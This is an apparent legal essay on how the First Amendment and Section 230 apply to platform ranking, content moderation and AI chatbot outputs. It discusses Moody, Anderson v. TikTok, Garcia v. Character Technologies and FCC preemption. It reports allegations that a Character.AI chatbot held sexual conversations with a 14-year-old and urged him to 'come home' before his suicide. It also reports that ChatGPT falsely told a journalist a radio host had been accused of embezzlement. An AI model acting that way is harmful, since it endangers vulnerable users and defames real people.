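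Many filters are less clear-cut, because the software learns from posts that a company's staff have labelled and applies a pattern nobody wrote down. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online* that *Moody* protects the enforcement of guidelines because humans used editorial discretion to develop them. When companies enforce guidelines through machine learning without much human oversight, EPIC thinks the expression may be more remote and deserve less protection. This reading draws more on Barrett and Alito than on Kagan, who did not distinguish between ways of applying a standard.

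Now suppose there is no such rule, and a recommender trained on engagement shows users something else because people tend to scroll past posts like this one. The company chose the goal, perhaps the minutes users spend watching, but has no view about the post. The majority reserved this question. Barrett suggested that the constitutional answer might differ for such a feed, and Alito's phrase "passive receptacle" may describe it. Candeub and his co-authors thought that ranking by clicks might be mere transmission. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about whether platforms had aided terrorism, a unanimous Supreme Court had likewise described recommendation algorithms as apparently "agnostic" about content.

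One objection is that newspapers also try to attract readers. A tabloid editor who prints whatever sells has the same rights as one who prints what is important, and choosing popularity over accuracy is itself a choice about what readers should see. But the tabloid editor knows what the story says, while a platform that ranks posts purely by engagement may not, and a court could reasonably give weight to that difference. Such feeds may be rare, though. Kagan noted that Facebook and YouTube rank posts mostly by users' interests and past behaviour, but also apply their own preferences.

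Even if a court decided that a pure engagement feed is not speech, the ruling would do little to help Candeub defend HB 20. That law forbids demoting a post because of its viewpoint, and a recommender that ignores viewpoint does not do this. His constitutional argument is therefore strongest for the software that the Texas law affects least. It would help more in defending laws that target personalised feeds themselves, such as California's law restricting "addictive feeds" for minors. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block most of that law on a facial challenge, because whether such an algorithm is expressive depends on facts that NetChoice had not established.

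Finally, the platform might tell a language model to remove "hateful" posts and give it no further instructions. The model classifies the post about religion as hateful, though it might have left the same sentence up if the user had presented it as an account of her own upbringing. The owners chose to ban hateful posts without defining "hateful". Under Kagan's opinion, the platform can argue that "no hateful posts" is a content standard and that the model applies it. Barrett doubted whether that is enough, and Alito would probably say that it isn't.

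A newspaper owner who tells a new deputy to keep hateful letters off the page still has editorial protection, even if the instruction is vague. But the deputy is a person who can exercise judgment on the paper's behalf, and it is unclear whether a model can. If a company writes ten pages of definitions, tests the model on sample posts and corrects the results it dislikes, the model becomes much more like the first filter. Barrett's worry is therefore serious when an owner gives a one-word instruction and never checks the results, but weaker when a company supervises its model closely.

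Candeub could use that worry against platforms, but he would have to change his reasoning. He said in 2022 that AI increases platforms' control and therefore their responsibility, while Barrett raised the possibility that AI may weaken the link between a platform and its decisions.

### Whose speech the First Amendment should protect

Stuart Minor Benjamin, a law professor at Duke University, argued in "Algorithms and Speech" (2013) that existing precedent covers most ranking, because people design the algorithm to pick out what is worth seeing and the choice remains theirs when software carries it out. He required a substantive message that someone sends and someone else can recognise, so software that merely moves data efficiently would not qualify. He also allowed that the argument would weaken if a machine's choices no longer reflected human ones. His approach fits Kagan's opinion well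 and explains why the written-rule filter is an easy case. It helps less with the language model, which is close to the limit he identified.

Austin and Levy (2025) would instead require "speech certainty", meaning that speakers must know what they are saying when they say it. A newspaper editor meets this requirement, but a platform does not know what its recommender will show each of two billion people. The requirement would therefore exclude most personalised feeds and probably the language model's deletions. It seems too strict if it means that a compiler must know every item, because the organisers in *Hurley* won without having checked everything that marchers would say.

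*Machine Manipulation*, an article in the University of Colorado's law review, accepts that platforms exercise some editorial control but argues that an AI editor does not serve First Amendment values. There is a good case for that view. Courts protect editors partly because people need information to govern themselves and partly because editors have opinions of their own to express. Software that maximises viewing time has no opinions, and it may keep people watching without informing them. But courts do not normally ask whether a publication is good for its readers before protecting it. A state that could regulate feeds for being manipulative would also have to decide which ones are manipulative.

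In "Beyond the Editorial Analogy", written after *Moody*, the law professors Kyle Langvardt and Alan Rozenshtein doubt that courts should spend so much effort comparing platforms with editors. They would judge a law mainly by its effect on users' speech. Courts would then not have to decide whether a language model can edit, and they would consider the people Candeub cares about, who lose their audience when a platform removes them. HB 20 might still be struck down, however. Banned users could speak again, but others might leave because the platform could no longer remove insults aimed at them. A court would need evidence about both groups, which is harder to get than an analogy but more relevant to what the law does.

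### The price of calling ranking speech

If a feed is the platform's own speech, a person it harms can argue that Section 230 does not apply, because the statute covers only information from others. Platforms would like their ranking to count as their own speech when a state regulates it, but not when someone sues them over it. Justice Thomas complained about this in 2024, when the Supreme Court declined to hear a suit against Snap, Snapchat's owner.

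Candeub's reading of the statute would limit the second claim. He thinks subsection (c)(1) applies only to disputes with three parties, as when one person sues a platform over what another person posted. On his reading, it doesn't apply when a user sues because the platform removed her own post, since there is no third party. If (c)(1) covered such suits, he argues, Congress would have had no reason to add (c)(2). Courts have answered that (c)(2) still has some use, since it can protect a service that helped create the content. His argument is still strong, because a special rule for removals looks odd if a general rule already covers them.

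Candeub is less convincing about *Zeran v. America Online*, the 1997 ruling that barred suits over a service's "exercise of a publisher's traditional editorial functions". He says a pronoun was misplaced and the court meant the editorial functions of users. But Zeran sued because AOL had been slow to take down a stranger's messages, and the court's examples included withdrawing and postponing content, which were AOL's decisions.

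For posts that stay up, Candeub would hold platforms to the old rule for telegraph companies and bookshops, which were liable if they knew that what they carried was unlawful. He says this follows from the text of Section 230, though he also cited the statute's "numerous textual ambiguities" when defending the FCC's power to interpret it. Rozenshtein (2023), in *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230*, also thinks many of the dominant interpretations have moved far from what Congress originally intended. He says the key question in most cases is what it means to treat a platform as the "publisher or speaker" of someone else's content.

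The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez* in 2023 without interpreting Section 230. The most important later ruling is *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania. TikTok's "For You" page showed ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. She tried it and died. Her mother sued, alleging that TikTok knew the challenge was spreading and was recommending it to children. The trial court dismissed the case under Section 230.

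The Third Circuit revived the lawsuit against TikTok eight weeks after *Moody*. Judge Patty Shwartz reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, "it follows" that it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230. TikTok had conceded that the complaint described an algorithm like those in *Moody*, so the court did not decide whether the same reasoning applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. It also suggested that TikTok might have had a stronger Section 230 defence if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

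The inference introduced by "it follows" is the weak point. A feed can be the platform's speech as a compilation while each video remains someone else's, just as a bookshop's choice of stock is its own but the novels are not. And if platforms lose immunity by exercising editorial judgment, they regain some of the incentive to moderate nothing, which Congress meant to remove in 1996. On the other hand, Anderson objected to TikTok's decision to show the video to a child, not merely to the video's existence, and no user made that decision.

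Judge Paul Matey agreed that the suit could continue, but his reasoning was much closer to Candeub's. He began with the history of telegraph companies and concluded that Section 230 protects TikTok for hosting videos, but not for distributing and recommending videos it knew could be harmful. This approach does not require a court to decide whether ranking is speech, so a platform would not lose its immunity merely by exercising editorial judgment. But platforms would have to act once they knew about a danger, and they might respond to any complaint by deleting the post. The Fourth Circuit rejected such liability in *Zeran* for that reason, and the extra deletions would run against Candeub's aim of having platforms remove less.

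Other courts have mostly not followed *Anderson*. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit dismissed a suit by the daughter of a pastor killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting, who alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the gunman. It held that arranging and ranking other people's posts is part of what a publisher does. In July 2025, in *Patterson v. Meta*, a New York appeals court ruled three to two that Section 230 barred similar claims about the 2022 Buffalo supermarket shooting. The majority added that if the feeds were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them instead. It described the platforms' position as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose". TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that defends broad immunity, filed a brief in *Patterson* in August 2026.

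The New York majority's answer is too broad as a general rule, because the First Amendment does not protect all harmful speech, as libel law shows. But courts seldom hold publishers liable for physical harm that readers suffer by acting on what they read, so plaintiffs like Anderson could overcome a Section 230 defense and still lose.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warns in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* that some judges see *Moody* as a way to remove Section 230's protection from personalised feeds. Platforms also suffered a procedural setback on 10 August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued, according to Mike Masnick on Techdirt's *section 230* page. Masnick, a critic of the ruling, says the statute's main benefit was to end bad cases as early as possible. The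 ruling does not decide who speaks through a feed, but platforms may have to pay for more of the litigation over that question.

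## What the argument implies for laws on AI outputs

A recommender algorithm arranges posts that people have written, but a chatbot writes the answer itself. How the First Amendment applies to laws on AI outputs (the text, images or sound that a generative model produces in response to a user) therefore depends on whether anybody is speaking at all, a question the court did not have to decide in *Moody*.

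None of the articles and opinion pieces that Candeub listed for the Senate appears from its title to discuss whether AI outputs are speech, so most of what follows applies his premises to a subject he has apparently not written about. A few items concern related topics. In August 2019 he wrote in Forbes about whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI would benefit China. A July 2023 paper on age verification, for the Center for Renewing America, has a web address that refers to a "proof of humanity" regime for "an AI-driven internet". He spoke on a panel about regulating algorithms in January 2025 and in a debate called "Section 230 in the Algorithmic Age" in February 2026.

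### Why a chatbot is hard to treat as a carrier

The carriers Candeub describes deliver their customers' messages. If a man who favours nude bathing asks a chatbot whether towns should allow it, he supplies a question and the company's software writes the reply. He isn't sending a message to another person, so the company has none to withhold.

The regulatory bargain also fails because Section 230 covers only information that someone else provides. Fortune (2025) quoted an expert who thought its protection would "almost certainly" not reach AI-generated content, though no court had settled the question. Justice Gorsuch suggested something similar at the *Gonzalez* argument in 2023, saying that software which writes poems or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that year to exclude generative AI from the statute expressly, but Senator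 Ted Cruz blocked it. If Gorsuch is right, AI companies never received the immunity that Candeub would use to justify regulating them. They might still have it for passages that a chatbot copies word for word from a website.

Candeub's point about market power is also weaker for chatbots. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, whereas someone who changes chatbots loses at most some saved conversations and a familiar tool. Chatbots pass the test of offering everyone the same contract, but so do most websites.

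The analogy works better when the user wants help with his own message. Suppose the man asks for a letter to the town council, which he will sign and send, and the chatbot refuses because of his opinion while writing letters for his opponents. That looks like a shop turning away a customer. However, in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a website designer to create wedding sites expressing a message she rejected, even though her business served the public. The company can rely on that decision if the letter is partly its own expression, but not if the chatbot is more like a typewriter. The carrier label does not help a court decide which description fits.

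### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first court to face the question avoided answering it. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. According to her complaint, Sewell had become attached to a chatbot that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from "Game of Thrones", some of their conversations were sexual, and the chatbot urged him to "come home" to it moments before his death. She alleged that the service was a defective product and that the companies had been negligent.

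Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the public has a First Amendment right to receive speech, whatever its source. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech, because the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She cited Barrett's doubts about AI in *Moody*. She also let the product claims proceed to the extent they concerned defects in the app, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas in the conversations.

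This ruling was narrow. A court deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the company could have raised the defence again with evidence about how its model works. Instead, the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms. A trial court's ruling also does not bind other courts. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, says the court "punted", which is fair, although the ruling let Garcia's suit continue.

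Two days before that ruling, a Georgia court decided a chatbot libel case without dwelling on who was speaking. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist neither believed nor published the claim, but Walters sued OpenAI. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the program warned users about errors and partly because Walters had not shown the fault that the First Amendment requires in libel cases. Courts will have many more chances to consider who is speaking. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

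### Who might be speaking

Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that AI outputs are nobody's protected speech. A model has no constitutional rights. Its user only asks a question, and someone who questions a librarian does not speak the librarian's reply. Its developer built a system that can produce almost any opinion, including many the developer has never considered, so a particular answer no more expresses the developer's thoughts than a child's remark expresses a parent's. Salib's main concern is that treating outputs as protected speech would endanger safety laws, such as a rule against giving out instructions for a biological weapon. He still thinks the First Amendment is relevant, and would have courts review laws on AI outputs under the less strict standards they use for rules on activities and tools that help people speak or listen.

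Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for TechFreedom, reaches the opposite result with two arguments. The first is that a developer's choices of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails are editorial control of the kind that *Moody* protects. The second rests on the user's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for instance, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The law violated the American addressees' First Amendment rights, even if the foreign senders had none.

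Salib and Barthold are each most convincing about different outputs. A developer that writes a policy on abortion questions, trains a model to follow it and tests the results has exercised judgment about those answers, and it is hard to see why the policy should lose protection because software applies it. When the same model makes up an accusation that a radio host embezzled money, the developer has expressed nothing. A court could protect the abortion answers as the developer's speech but not the accusation, though it would need to find out how closely the developer had shaped each.

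The listener's right avoids that inquiry because it does not depend on anyone having meant anything. It would be odd if a state could stop adults from asking a machine about socialism merely because the machine has no opinions. Because the right belongs to the user, however, a company can make only limited use of it. It is a strong argument against a law that keeps answers from people who want them, but a much weaker one against a law requiring companies to tell users what they are talking to, or against a suit by a user the product has injured.

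In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) thinks restrictions on AI can raise serious constitutional issues if they affect human speakers or listeners, so he also does not need to settle whether a machine speaks. He would ask whether a restriction targets a viewpoint, a subject or neither. Lyons, a law professor writing for the American Enterprise Institute, concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected speech and that courts should handle AI lawsuits accordingly. That would not end the lawsuits, since people can still be sued for some kinds of speech, such as libel and fraud.

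Denying protection could also hurt people who use AI to speak. An article in the Columbia Journalism Review warns that a journalist who drafts a column with a model might have less protection than one who writes it unaided, and that officials might demand the prompts or an unpublished story. Salib's position need not go that far, because a person who adopts a text and publishes it is speaking, even if a model drafted it. The difficulty is deciding how much the person must contribute. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* imagines a man who tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI" and leaves it to choose the targets, words, images and outlets. The essay considers borrowing from copyright law, which protects only what a human author contributed. Copyright decides who may own a work, though, and people have always been free to repeat slogans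 and hand out leaflets they did not write.

Candeub's distinction between editing and carrying other people's speech does not show which of these views is right, because a chatbot company carries no one's message and may or may not be editing. His premises are more useful when applied to particular laws.

### A duty to disclose that the user is talking to a machine

Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must repeat the reminder at least every three hours.

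A notice requirement is easy to defend on Candeub's premises, because it stops no customer's message and regulators have long required carriers to publish their terms and prices. But it raises a constitutional issue even if outputs are not speech, because the notice is a statement that the state compels the company to make.

*Moody* leads to much the same result. Kagan pointed to *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) for the parts of the Florida and Texas laws that required platforms to explain removals. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and is not unduly burdensome. A notice that a chatbot is a machine is clearly factual, but a warning that chatbots damage children's minds would be easier to challenge.

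The duty to disclose is harder to defend when it falls on people who use AI to express themselves. Christopher Kohls made a parody campaign advertisement with an artificial version of Kamala Harris's voice, and a 2024 California law on deceptive election content would have required a label on it. A federal judge blocked most of that law in October 2024, noting that a label of the required size would have filled Kohls's screen. A disclosure law is therefore easiest to defend when it applies to the company running a live chatbot and exempts the person who publishes what a model helped to make.

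### A rule that answers be politically neutral

Republican politicians have already pressured AI companies over bias. *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, an article in Platformer, reports that Representative Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies in March 2025 to learn whether the Biden administration had pressed them to "censor lawful speech" in AI products. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. That order governs only what the government buys, unlike a hypothetical state law requiring every chatbot to answer the public's political questions neutrally.

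Candeub's defence of HB 20 does not cover a neutrality rule for chatbots, though the two may sound alike. The Texas law protects users whose opinions a platform would otherwise remove, but a chatbot rule would govern only the company's answers and so protect no user's opinion. It is closer to the fairness doctrine, under which the FCC once required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present opposing views. The Supreme Court upheld that doctrine in 1969 because broadcast frequencies are scarce, a reason that applies only to broadcasters.

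A neutrality statute would also give officials the influence that Candeub wants to take away from them. To enforce it, someone in government would have to read answers about abortion or immigration and decide which are slanted. A company facing fines would have good reason to find out in advance what that person thinks. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from four AI companies because their chatbots had ranked Trump poorly on antisemitism. Such a statute would give demands like his a firmer legal basis.

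If answers are the developer's expression, the neutrality rule would almost certainly fail under *Moody*, since a state may not regulate private speech to improve the balance of debate. It would probably fail on Salib's view as well. The Court held in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) that the government may not selectively penalise speech for its viewpoint, even when the speech falls into an unprotected category, and the same reasoning should extend to a tool that people use to inform themselves. Requiring neutrality also involves a political choice, because the legislature has to treat some questions as having two respectable sides and others as having one. This weakens the defence someone could offer that neutrality favours no viewpoint.

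A state could borrow more from Candeub's argument by forbidding AI companies to close a customer's account because of the customer's opinions. Such a law would protect customers without regulating the AI's answers, and Candeub's comparison with employment law fits it fairly well. It would also do little for people who complain about biased answers.

### Liability for harmful answers to a minor

When a company's chatbot encourages a child to hurt himself, no customer wrote the words, so on Candeub's first premise the company should be responsible for them as an editor would be. His 2022 argument that control brings responsibility applies more strongly here, because a developer has more control over its own model than a platform has over billions of posts. Of the three laws, this one follows most directly from his work.

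His recent writing on obscenity supports the same conclusion for sexual conversations. Candeub (2026), in *Restoring Obscenity Regulation in an Internet Age*, argues that American legislatures extended obscenity law to each new medium as it spread, from cheap printing to radio and television, until courts stopped them from doing so online. Even telegraph companies, which normally had to accept every message, could refuse obscene ones. Candeub would presumably see no reason to exempt chatbots. The Supreme Court has allowed states to keep sexual material from minors since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), so a state need not prove that outputs are unprotected to act on the sexual conversations in a case like Garcia's. But in 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, so it would be risky to extend this reasoning to every harmful subject.

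Treating the company as an editor also gives it an editor's defences. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable, reasoning that the threat of such suits would discourage people from sharing ideas. If a chatbot's answer is like a page of that book, *Moody* and *Winter* together would defeat many claims. But the court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. A homework helper that gives a depressed child dangerous advice is arguably software of that kind.

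Conway's ruling in *Garcia* already separates claims about a product's design from claims about what its characters said. A parent who says the company should have checked ages, limited late-night use or shown a crisis line is objecting to the design, and could do so whatever the characters said. If she says that one sentence caused her son's death, it matters much more whether the First Amendment protects that sentence. In practice the claims overlap, because a filter that blocks encouragement of suicide is a design feature that works by screening content.

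The company could lose even if the model's outputs were protected speech. As a teenager, Michelle Carter pressed her boyfriend by phone and text to go through with killing himself. Massachusetts courts upheld her manslaughter conviction and rejected her First Amendment defence. Her words were plainly speech, and it would be strange to give a company more protection for similar words from a machine. But Carter's conviction depended on her state of mind, and a model may not have one, so plaintiffs would have to show what the company knew. Internal safety tests or earlier complaints could be important evidence.

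### The FCC and state AI laws

The FCC has considered both requiring disclosures and overriding state AI laws. In February 2024 it ruled that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. That summer it proposed requiring disclosures in AI-generated calls and, separately, in broadcast political advertisements that use AI. Brendan Carr, who later became chairman, dissented from the second proposal. Neither proposal dealt with chatbots in general, and the FCC had adopted neither when the administration changed in January 2025.

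Under Carr, the FCC turned to state laws. In July 2025, when Candeub was general counsel, Carr said a team run mainly from the Office of General Counsel would handle the FCC's part of the White House AI plan, according to Communications Daily's *Carr* (2025). The article does not name Candeub, and his office's role is not evidence of his views. He spoke that September at a Federalist Society event titled "Preemption and Power: The Federal-State Tug of War in Communications Policy".

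The same month, the FCC opened an inquiry into whether state or local limits on AI were effectively prohibiting wireline telecommunications service. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations* reports that Carr was looking for AI laws that "inhibit infrastructure build investment". An inquiry only gathers comments, but Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* (2025) reports that 23 attorneys general, two of them Republicans, urged the commission in December not to issue a ruling that overrode state AI laws. They said it had no authority to do so.

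In a December 2025 order, President Trump told the FCC to "initiate a proceeding" on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI that would supersede conflicting state laws, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" or that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The order treats some state AI laws as threats to free speech, whereas Candeub's work on platforms defends the states' power to regulate.

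The FCC's authority to preempt state AI laws is doubtful. The agency may override state rules that effectively prohibit telecommunications service, but a law on what a chatbot tells a teenager does not prevent anyone from providing that service. Commissioner Anna Gomez, a Democrat, said in July 2025 that the Communications Act gives the FCC no authority over AI. A federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that broadband is not a telecommunications service. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, argues in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* that an AI service reached over broadband therefore no longer comes "via telecommunications" and falls outside even the lightly regulated category of information services. Republicans had fought for years to keep broadband out of the telecommunications category in order to limit the FCC's power over the internet. If Public Knowledge is right, the ruling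 also limits what a Republican commission can do about state AI laws.
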